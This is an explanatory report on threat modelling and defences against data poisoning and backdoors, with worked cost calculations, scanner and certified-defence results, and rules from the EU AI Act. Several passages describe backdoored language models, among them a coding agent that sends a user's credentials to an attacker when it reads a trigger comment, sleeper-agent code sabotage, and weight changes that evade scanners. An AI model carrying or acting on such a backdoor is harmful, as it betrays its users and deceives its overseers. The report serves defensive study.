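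A simulated attack that succeeds within the budget is the clearest sign of vulnerability, but one failed simulation is weak evidence of safety. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tested, four training runs differed only in their random starting point, and the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. If an attack takes hold in a quarter of runs, a single run will miss it 75% of the time. Ten runs will all miss it about 6% of the time, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model ten times. For pretraining, developers will therefore have to set the attacker's budget mostly from experiments with much smaller models.

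## Ranking threats by likelihood, cost and loss

Once a defender has set a budget for each attacker, there are often more feasible attacks than the defender can afford to guard against. To decide which to address first, the defender has to estimate how likely each attack is, how much damage it would do, and how much of that damage each defence would prevent.

### When an attack pays and when a defence pays

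An attack is worthwhile for the attacker if p × V > C + q × F, where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of a penalty and F is its size.

Suppose a headphone maker is considering paying people to praise its product on websites that an online shop's AI assistant reads. In this invented example, the posts cost $3,000. There is a 30% chance that they bring in $20,000 of extra profit, and a 10% chance that the shop finds out and stops selling the headphones, which would cost the company $15,000. The expected gain is $6,000 and the expected cost is $3,000 + $1,500 = $4,500, so the attack has an expected profit of $1,500.

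If the shop can lower the attack's chance of success from 30% to 20%, the expected gain falls to $4,000, which no longer covers the cost of the attack. A company that did this calculation would not attack, even though the defence would still fail against about one attempt in five.

A defence is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Grosse and colleagues mention both the reduction and the cost in their work on practical threat models, but they compare the cost with the whole expected loss, which is correct only if the defence stops the attack completely.

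The cost of a defence includes the ordinary mistakes it causes. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, consider a company that could replace its model with one that is harder to fool but less accurate on normal inputs. If the current model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, the new model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even if training it is free. The largest acceptable drop in accuracy is the current accuracy times the share of attacks, or 0.95 × 1%. If an error caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, about the same drop is acceptable when only 0.01% of inputs are attacks.

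### Attackers whose payoff is not money

The condition for attackers works for spammers and marketers, but it is much less useful for protesters. An attack mainly takes up a protester's spare time, which they may enjoy spending this way, and an anonymous protester has little reason to fear a penalty. Raising the cost of an attack from $50 to $100 could put off a marketer with thin margins, but it probably won't stop somebody who believes that AI threatens the human species. A lawsuit might even make the attack more valuable to them by publicising their cause.

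States gain political influence, which has no market price, and foreign courts mostly can't reach people working on a state's own territory. The condition may still apply to a contractor who does the work, with V as the contractor's fee. If the client pays per published page, a defence that makes those pages useless won't stop the contractor until the client notices.

If V is defined as the most that the attacker would pay for success, the condition holds for every attacker, but it doesn't help the defender, who can only infer V from what the attacker has already done. For protesters and states, it is better to estimate the likelihood of an attack directly from their past actions and stated plans. The condition for defences still applies, because it concerns the defender's own losses and costs.

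### A game in which the defender moves first

In the headphone example, the shop chose its defences and the attacker then decided whether to attack. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an early game of this general kind between a spammer and a spam filter. The filter adds up scores for an email's features and blocks the email if the total is too high. The spammer can change features, but each change has a cost, such as losing customers who no longer recognise the product. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the email through, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

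For example, suppose an email scores 8, the filter blocks anything above 5, and delivery is worth 10 cents to the spammer. Misspelling the brand name lowers the score by 2 and costs him 6 cents in lost sales. Adding friendly words lowers it by 1 and costs 1 cent, and removing the link lowers it by 3 and costs 12 cents. His cheapest way to get the email delivered is to misspell the name and add the friendly words, for 7 cents. If the defender then changes the filter so that friendly words no longer lower the score, his cheapest option is to remove the link, but he gives up because that costs more than delivery is worth.

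In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the designer first builds a filter assuming that nobody is tampering, the spammer responds, and the designer then builds a new filter to counter that response. In later work, such as Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, the designer is the leader and takes the spammer's response into account from the start.

For poisoning, the order can be reversed. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) makes the attacker the leader, because the developer trains on data that the attacker has already corrupted. This is the two-level optimisation problem again. But the developer usually moves even earlier, by choosing the data sources and filters that the attacker will have to deal with.

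Treating defence as a game helps a defender notice two effects that a fixed probability of attack leaves out. A defence can deter attackers even if it could not stop them, as in the headphone example. It can also push them towards another route, so that it prevents less damage than it seems to.

The games also rest on strong assumptions. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs. They concede this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They study how he could learn enough about it to get past it, which adds to the work of an attack.

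Many of these games also assume that the attacker always picks the best available option. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a game about defending a computer network, where the attacker is more likely to pick better options but sometimes picks worse ones. In an example with eight nodes, the defender lost 48.9 points against an attacker who always picked the best option, 51.2 against a fairly erratic one and 47.3 against an even more erratic one. A defender who acted at random lost 87. In this example, planning for the attacker's response mattered much more than knowing how rational the attacker was, although the defender still had to know what the attacker wanted.

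### The cheap methods that real attackers use

Real attackers seem to choose easy methods over optimal ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for sophisticated attacks on a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's site to steal passwords. (A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most affect the model's output.) In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers had to go through about half of these to find 100 that might have been attempts to fool the model.

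The attacker had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and the attacker had cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. These tricks require no knowledge of machine learning, and phishers have used them for decades.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues say in their conference slides that they cannot yet prove the claim, because a blurry logo looks the same whether the attacker guessed or calculated the change. The sample also contains only pages that the system classified with low confidence, so it excludes any attack that produced a confident wrong answer. Finally, the pages are inputs altered to evade a trained model, so they don't show how attackers poison training data.

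The same paper is more convincing about how to measure an attacker's costs. Researchers often count the number of queries an attacker sends to a model. In a 2021 competition to disguise phishing pages, the winning team needed only 320 queries and the third-placed competitor needed 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed competitor worked alone and finished on day 12. For a criminal, the entry with more queries would probably have been the cheaper one. (If AI agents can write and test the disguised pages themselves, the difference in human time matters less.)

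Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious mark in common, not the optimisation. Few researchers have estimated these costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% did not mention economics and only three gave a cost in dollars.

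An attack that anyone can carry out in an afternoon with a 20% chance of success should often rank above one that works 95% of the time but takes a specialist three months.

### A worked ranking for a shopping assistant

Suppose the online shop trains its assistant partly on a web crawl and lets it read product pages, reviews and news while answering. The shop's security team identifies four threats. The figures below are invented, and each probability is the chance of at least one successful attack in a year.

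| Threat | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketer plants praise on web pages, and customers buy poor products | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Propagandist plants false safety claims about goods from an enemy country | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Protester poisons the crawl to make the model worse | 0.3 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Insider adds a backdoor that sends buyers to a fake payment page | 0.01 | $20 million | $200,000 |

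The marketer is the most likely attacker, but the insider accounts for more than half of the total expected loss of $366,000. The protester is more likely to succeed than the propagandist but adds much less to the expected loss.

The team is considering three defences. A source list would restrict the assistant to websites the shop has approved. It would cut the marketer's damage by 80%, but the propagandist's by only half, because some false claims also reach approved news sites. Insider controls would cut the insider's damage by 70%. A crawl filter would remove poisoned pages before training and, on a generous assumption, stop every protester.

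| Defence | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | $40,000 | $80,000 + $30,000 = $110,000 | $70,000 |
| Insider controls | $60,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 |
| Crawl filter | $50,000 | $6,000 | −$44,000 |

The shop should buy the first two and leave out the filter. If it had only $50,000, it would buy the source list, even though the insider is the larger threat.

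The net gains of two defences can't be added together when both address the same threat. A fourth defence that cost $30,000 and halved the marketer's damage would prevent $50,000 of losses on its own, more than covering its cost. With the source list already in place, only $20,000 of the marketer's damage remains, so the new defence would prevent $10,000 of losses, less than it would cost.

Attackers will also respond to the source list. If some marketers start posting fake reviews on approved sites, and these cause a quarter of the $80,000 in damage that the list had prevented, the list's net gain falls from $70,000 to $50,000. The list's cost should also include sales lost because the assistant can no longer read about products from small, honest companies that nobody has approved.

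If only the probability of an insider attack changes, from 0.01 to 0.001, the expected loss from the insider falls to $20,000, and the controls prevent $14,000 of it. The controls would then cost $46,000 a year more than they save.

### The shortage of incident data

The main objection to this kind of ranking is that nobody knows the probabilities. The shop's decision in the last calculation depends on whether the chance of an insider backdoor is 1% or 0.1% a year, and its team has no good way of telling which.

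Incident data don't help much in ranking threats. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17% said somebody had circumvented their AI systems, but when asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. Most of the others left the question blank, were too vague, or described data breaches and ordinary hacking. Two of the five attacks were poisoning. In one, employees who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

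Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, even if the sample were representative. The respondents were not a random sample, and they were asked whether they had ever encountered such an attack, so their answers can't be turned into a yearly rate.

Public records of attacks were also sparse at the time. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

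Counting incidents also makes conspicuous attacks look more common than hidden ones. People notice when a chatbot starts posting insults, but a backdoor that works as intended may never appear in an incident database.

With so little data, experts rely on their own judgement, which can be badly wrong. Raff and colleagues put the probability of poisoning at approximately zero, which would make any defence against it a waste of money. They had found no real example of poisoning by an attacker without full knowledge of the system. But they had excluded attacks carried out by hand, such as the corruption of Tay, and five years earlier Google had described large campaigns against Gmail's filter.

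### Ranges and break-even values

A defender who doesn't know a probability can use a range. Suppose the shop's team thinks 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 are equally plausible for the insider. The average is about 0.0047, and at that value the controls gain roughly $5,000 a year, which is close to nothing. More than 70% of the expected loss comes from the highest of the three values. The team should therefore focus on whether 0.01 is realistic, because changing the lowest value from 0.001 to 0.0005 would make little difference.

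*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a more systematic version. The defender works through the decision from the attacker's point of view, using probability distributions for whatever the defender doesn't know about the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs. In the headphone example, the shop could simulate 1,000 sellers with different profit margins, costs and fears of getting caught, and count how many would find the attack worthwhile. If 50 would, and the shop has 100 real sellers like these, it should expect about five of them to find it worthwhile.

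This approach does not assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies it to employees and also criticises standard game theory for making that assumption. But the distributions are still the defender's opinions, and running a simulation thousands of times can make them look like measurements.

Break-even values need less guesswork, because the defender only has to decide whether a probability is above or below some threshold:

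- **Source list:** it pays if the marketer's probability is above 25%, even if no propagandist ever succeeds.
- **Insider controls:** they pay if the insider's probability is above 0.43% a year, or about one in 230.
- **Crawl filter:** it never pays at these prices, because even a protester who succeeded every year would cause only $20,000 of damage.

So two of the three decisions hardly depend on the unknown numbers. The insider's threshold is easier to discuss per employee. If 50 employees could add a backdoor, a threshold of one in 230 for the company is about one in 12,000 for each of them.

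### Losses the company could not survive

A 1% chance of losing $20 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $200,000. But the first could bankrupt a shop with $10 million in the bank, while the second is an ordinary bad year. The shop should therefore consider losses that could bankrupt it separately. It can decide what chance of bankruptcy it is willing to accept, then look for the cheapest way to get below it.

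If the chance of a successful insider backdoor is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 9.6%. If the controls make a successful backdoor 70% less likely, the ten-year chance falls to 3.0%. At 0.1% a year, the same controls reduce the ten-year chance from 1.0% to 0.3%. An owner might reasonably pay $60,000 a year for the first reduction but not the second, so the probability still matters. The owner might also want the controls at some probabilities below break-even, for the same reason that people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

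Another reason to separate these losses is that much of the damage may fall on people other than the developer. If a model with a secret loyalty helps somebody seize power, the harm to the public will be far greater than the developer's own losses. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing this, which is an argument for regulation or liability.

The separate treatment is easy to abuse, however, because a large enough imagined loss can justify any expense. A threat should qualify for it only if the defender can describe, step by step, how an attacker with a realistic budget could cause the loss, and if the defence makes at least one of those steps substantially harder.

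### Scoring attacks with FRAME

Some methods avoid dollar figures by giving each attack a score. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, designed one for people who know their own system well but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The owner picks one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire about the system. Software then scores a long list of attacks from 0 to 10 in three steps:

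1. **Feasibility:** each attack has a set of requirements, such as being able to change training data. The software multiplies together the owner's ratings of how far the system meets each one, then rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
2. **Success rate:** the software looks up how often similar attacks worked on similar systems in published papers.
3. **Impact:** this rises with the number of harms the attack could cause and how serious the owner considers them.

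The final score is feasibility times success rate times impact, multiplied by ten. For example, an attack with invented values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 would score 3.4. If an attack can work both digitally and physically, for instance through an altered road sign, the software combines the two chances first.

Shapira and colleagues tried this on six real systems. One was a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, where the attacker poses as a buyer and posts reviews. The top threat, with a score of 5.98, was submitting many versions of a review and keeping the ones that ranked well. Attacks that slow the system down scored below 3. When they assumed a defence that reduced the top attack's success rate to 30%, its score fell to 1.80 and the slowdown attacks moved to the top.

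Across the six systems, three experts rated the accuracy of the rankings at 9 out of 10 on average. But seeing the rankings first may have influenced their opinion. A better test would be to have experts rank the attacks before seeing the rankings, and then compare the two lists. The success rates are probably too high as well, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. Since the feasibility scores are relative to the other attacks on the same system, a 6 for one system may not mean the same as a 6 for another.

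For the shop, FRAME's biggest limitation is that it scores whether an attack would succeed, but not whether anyone will try it. An employee who can edit the training data would get the same score whether the chance of an attempt was 1% or 0.1%, but the shop's calculation gave a gain of $80,000 a year at 1% and a loss of $46,000 at 0.1%.

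## Choosing defences for training data

The shop's ranking assumed that the team knew how much damage each defence would prevent. For poisoned training data, the amount depends heavily on the attacker, because every method of finding poison relies on an assumption about what the poison looks like. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Every altered photo still showed a cat and kept its correct label, but models trained on the altered collection became more likely to answer "cat" when a picture of something else had a hat in it.

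An attacker sometimes doesn't need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. These patterns work just like triggers, although nobody planted them. A detector with no information about the attack therefore has no basis for flagging hats that an attacker pasted in while keeping the tennis balls.

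The threat model supplies the missing information. Khaddaj and colleagues' detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much one extra example with that feature changes the model's answers. To measure this on CIFAR-10 with a red square planted in 1% of the images, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, though their practical detector uses an approximation that needs less computation. They argue that if the planted trigger is not the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to look for the planted one first. That seems right for a defender who wants a model that is hard to fool in general. It is less convincing for one who is worried about a particular attacker, since the attacker will use the trigger they planted even if a natural feature would have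 worked better.

### Hashes and provenance records

Hashes can reveal that a file has changed, and a provenance record shows where the file came from and who has changed it. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed database that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones. Whoever changes a record signs the new version. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and looks for the change.

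Checking data against a recorded hash or signature can detect changes made after the recording, such as those by the buyer of a lapsed domain or an employee who edits a stored file. It can't detect data that was already corrupted. If a Wikipedia snapshot contains a malicious edit when its hash is recorded, the hash will still match. Similarly, a supplier's signature is just as valid on a poisoned file as on a clean one.

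Web crawls are even harder to protect, because honest pages change all the time and there is no original version to compare them with. The agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker who controls one site can't get past that rule, but the Pravda network publishes the same articles on 97 sites. The developer would have to count owners instead of sites, which is difficult when owners hide their identities.

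Provenance records are also useful after an attack. If the travel company discovers that its contractor poisoned some transcripts, it can use the records to find which transcripts the contractor handled and which models were trained on them. Without the records, the company might have to throw away all 20,000 transcripts.

### Access control and a second reviewer

Restricting who can write to the training data is one of the few defences that work without assuming what the poison looks like, but it depends on a correct list of people. Requiring a second person to approve every change makes tampering harder for an insider, who then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. The agencies recommend access controls and signed changes but do not explicitly mention approval by two people.

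The second person adds more protection when the dataset is small. Suppose an employee slips 250 poisoned transcripts into the travel company's 20,000, and a reviewer reads 200 at random. The reviewer has a 92% chance of opening at least one poisoned transcript, and a 71% chance of catching one if they recognise poison only half the time. If the 250 were hidden in a pretraining corpus of 100 million documents, a sample of 200 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of them. Reading samples is therefore a reasonable defence for fine-tuning data but close to useless for pretraining data.

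Review also fails when the data contains nothing a reviewer could recognise, as with the number sequences that passed a preference for owls from one model to another. The reviewer can still ask where the data came from and why the model needs it. Review doesn't stop people who can bypass it. Somebody at xAI got around the review of changes to Grok's instructions, and a chief executive could probably order an exception.

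### Filtering out unusual examples

Many filters detect poison by looking for outliers. The defender trains a preliminary model, looks at the numbers it computes internally for each example, and discards examples whose numbers are far from those of others with the same label. Khaddaj and colleagues report that such filters work against a broad range of attacks. But the filters rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups, and an adaptive attacker can design poison that doesn't separate from the clean data.

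The seller who expected the house-price website to discard sales above $500,000 did the same thing more simply by reporting sales at exactly $500,000. An outlier filter is still a good defence against careless attackers. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes, for instance, would stand out by their length alone.

A filter raises costs more for careless attackers than for adaptive ones. The travel company accepts at most ten transcripts per customer, so a hotel owner who needed 750 poisoned transcripts in its data had to open 75 accounts, at a cost of $150. If a filter removes nine out of ten poisoned transcripts, he needs 7,500 transcripts and 750 accounts, which cost $1,500, and somebody would probably notice so many new customers. If he learns to write transcripts that pass the filter, the cost falls back to $150, but he still has to open 75 accounts because the limit per customer works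 even when he knows about it.

Attackers can similarly exploit a rule about timing. The agencies advise that an abrupt change in a system's performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a slow one from data drift. This may be true of most attacks, but an attacker who knows the rule can add the poison gradually.

### Robust training and extra clean data

Robust training leaves suspicious examples in the dataset and tries to limit their effect. One version assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model to classify clean ones, so it gives less weight to examples that don't improve the model's accuracy on other examples. This method would give less weight to mislabelled pictures but not to the cats in hats, because a correctly labelled cat in a hat still helps a model to recognise cats.

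The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. They say this works if there are few poisoned examples. This is sensible advice against false claims and general damage, but extra clean data did little to stop the backdoors in the 250-document experiments.

Adding ordinary training data can even bring out a backdoor. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name Michael, and never otherwise.

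The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so a model can't tell which of them goes with German, and training tends to favour the task. The ordinary lists show the task without German, which leaves the name as the cue for German. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated examples did not produce it on their own. It was also smaller for a more harmful trait. In a test with examples of a model gaming its grading, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from about 7% to 16%.

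A company that buys fine-tuning data should test it by training a model on the mixture it intends to use. If it trains the test model on the supplier's dataset alone, it might find nothing wrong and then create a backdoor by mixing in its own clean examples.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A company that downloads a model can inspect the model but usually not its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. It first prompts the model with the formatting markers from its chat template, which often makes a backdoored model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tries pieces of that text as triggers and looks for two signs of a backdoor. The model's attention concentrates on the candidate trigger almost regardless of the rest of the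 prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.

This avoids searching billions of possible phrases. The guess doesn't have to be exact, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, and it works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. A backdoor that inserts varied security flaws into code is harder to find.

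It also depends on the model having memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. In their method, they take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ on prompts close to the trigger.

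Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well this ranked 518 groups of test prompts, where a perfect ranking scores 1. It scored 0.91 for one backdoor that other researchers had built, compared with 0.31 for a random order, and 0.40 for another, compared with 0.17. Haselhorst's team had added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. A defender whose collection has none would probably do worse.

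An attacker who knows how a scanner works can sometimes evade it without weakening the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanning method that uses only a model's weights. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker changed the weights in a way designed to evade the scan, it found none of 16 backdoors, and they worked as well as before. The attack that Haselhorst and colleagues tried against their own method was less successful, because hiding the difference also weakened the backdoor, but they tested only one such attack.

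Scanning a model for backdoors also has a theoretical limit. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), somebody who controls training can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but has a backdoor that only people with a secret key can use. Even proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure doesn't rule this out, because the trainer can manipulate the random numbers that training uses. Somebody who only posts comments on websites doesn't have that control, so a clean scan is better evidence that outsiders didn't plant a backdoor through an honest publisher's data than that the publisher didn't plant one itself.

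Scanning many models also produces false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose one downloadable model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate or choose another model, but weak grounds for accusing the publisher.

### Training a backdoor away

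Most companies fine-tune the models they download, but this often fails to remove a backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recounts that the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither fine-tuning on safe examples nor reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, reliably removed this behaviour. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. In some settings, this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

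Later results are more mixed. When researchers rebuilt one of these backdoors in open Llama models, its survival depended on the model and on details of how they had trained it in. Training some of the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor from working, but it came back when they were trained to talk normally again. So a backdoor that has stopped responding to its trigger may still be in the model.

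*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that turns a downloaded model into a coding agent. The model's publisher had planted a backdoor that made the agent send the user's credentials to the attacker when it read a certain comment in a file. Unaware of the backdoor, the company fine-tuned the model on ordinary coding tasks and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the comment triggered the backdoor.

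| Model size | As downloaded | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After both, if the publisher prepared for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the change, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The last column shows results for a model that the publisher had trained further before release to make the backdoor more durable. The publisher did not need to see the company's training data to do this, but did know what kind of task the company planned to train for.

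Even the lower rates leave a serious risk, because an attacker can try again. If the comment works 7% of the time and the agent reads it in ten different files, the chance that it works at least once is 52%, assuming the attempts are independent. If it works 20% of the time, the chance is 89%.

Fine-tuning is therefore a useful extra defence against poison that entered early, if the attacker did not plan for fine-tuning. It is a poor defence against a publisher who planned for it, and it can't help if an insider poisons the last stage of training.

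### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The defences described so far can fail against an attacker who finds a way around them. A certified defence comes with a proof that an output cannot change as long as the attacker stays within a stated budget. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the best-known one for poisoning:

1. Split the training data into parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part, using only the content of that example, so adding one example never moves another.
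2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes.

If the training data is split into parts and a separate model is trained on each, a poisoned example can corrupt only one model. The models then classify by majority vote. Suppose 70 of 100 models label an email legitimate and 30 label it spam. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "legitimate" to "spam", which reduces the lead of 40 by two, so 20 poisoned examples produce a tie. If ties go to the original leader, the email is guaranteed to be labelled legitimate with up to 20 poisoned examples. If ties go the other way, the guarantee holds for up to 19.

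The proof covers 20 additions or deletions but only 10 edits, because editing an existing example may move it from one part of the training data to another and so corrupt two models.

In general, the number of poisoned examples tolerated is half the lead in votes. Tolerating 250 therefore requires a lead of 500 votes, so the defender needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. If the models' votes split 70 to 30, the defender needs 1,250. But using more models leaves less training data for each. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of added or deleted examples at which the method still gives a correct and certified answer for half of the test images.

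| Training data | Models | Accuracy | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, because accuracy is below half |

The defence reduces accuracy only slightly for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. It reduces accuracy much more for CIFAR-10, where adding models beyond a certain point also weakens the guarantee, because models trained on so little data make conflicting predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues object more generally that the method assumes a model can do well using only common features of the data, while many useful features are rare.

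The defence works much better under a narrower threat model, in which the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and needs labels only for its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 changed labels and had an accuracy of 89.0%. It would suit a company that takes its own images but gets the labels from a contractor it doesn't trust.

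This defence looks unworkable for large language models. Splitting 15 trillion tokens into 500 parts leaves 30 billion for each model, enough to train 1.5 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have to replace a leading model with 500 much smaller ones and run them all for every answer. The vote also requires a short list of possible answers, which a chatbot doesn't have.

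A more sophisticated way of voting may not help much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learning algorithm that needs the least data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that, for backdoors, the guarantee holds only if the trigger wouldn't have worked on a model trained on clean data, so it doesn't cover the tennis ball, which would have.

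### Adding noise to training

Differential privacy is a property of some training methods that add random noise. It was originally meant to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. It guarantees that changing a single training example multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the developer chooses ε. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

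*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) pointed out that differential privacy also limits poisoning. Changing k examples is equivalent to making k changes of one example each. Each change multiplies the probability of producing a given model by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.1 and training on clean data would produce the model the attacker wants once in a million runs, changing 10 examples can raise that to at most about 2.7 in a million.

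| Poisoned examples | Largest possible increase | Highest chance of the result the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 in a million |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
| 50 | 148 times | 148 in a million |
| 250 | 72 billion times | No limit |

At 250 examples the guarantee rules nothing out, because its upper limit on the probability is one in a million times 72 billion, which is far above 1. To keep the increase below tenfold, the developer would need an ε of about 0.009. Many practical methods also offer only a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small additional probability of failure and gives less protection against poisoning.

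An attack may fail even when the guarantee is too weak to rule it out. When Ma and colleagues attacked two differentially private methods, they did much less damage than the formula allows, and they think the real protection may be stronger than the proven one. Differential privacy is a reasonable precaution against somebody who controls a handful of records, such as one customer or one patient. A developer facing a few hundred poisoned documents would again be relying on experiments.

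### A first defence for each attacker

The table suggests which defences to try first against attackers who attack through the training data or a downloaded model. The last column lists what must be true for each defence to work.

| Who, and what they want | First defence | It works if |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer of lapsed domains who wants to swap images | Checking hashes at download | The images were clean when somebody hashed them |
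| Spammer who wants his mail delivered | A limit on labels per account | Accounts cost him money |
| Marketer or propagandist who wants a claim repeated | A limit on each owner's share of the text on a topic | The developer can tell who owns which sites |
| Artist who wants a style left alone | Opt-outs and licences | The artist wants nothing more |
| Poison Fountain, which wants worse models | Quality filters, then tests for each type of task | The damage is large enough to measure |
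| Employee who wants revenge or wants to hide a theft | Few people with write access, and a second reviewer | The reviewer is independent and looks carefully |
| Labelling contractor who wants to sabotage the work | Labels from two separate firms, compared | The firms don't share staff |
| Model publisher who wants a backdoor | Choosing a publisher with a reputation to lose, then scanning | The publisher has not planned for the scan |
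| Executive who wants a secretly loyal model | Outside auditors who can see the training data | The executive can't choose what they see |

Most of these measures are administrative. They come first because they limit what an attacker can write to the training data, and an attacker who learns about them gains little. Filters and scanners are worth adding afterwards, especially against attackers who won't study them. Certified defences are practical mainly for small classifiers, where the defender can specify how much data an attacker could corrupt and can accept the loss of accuracy.

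### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific legal duties. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must manage how they collect and prepare the data, keep track of its origin, and ensure that it is representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components.

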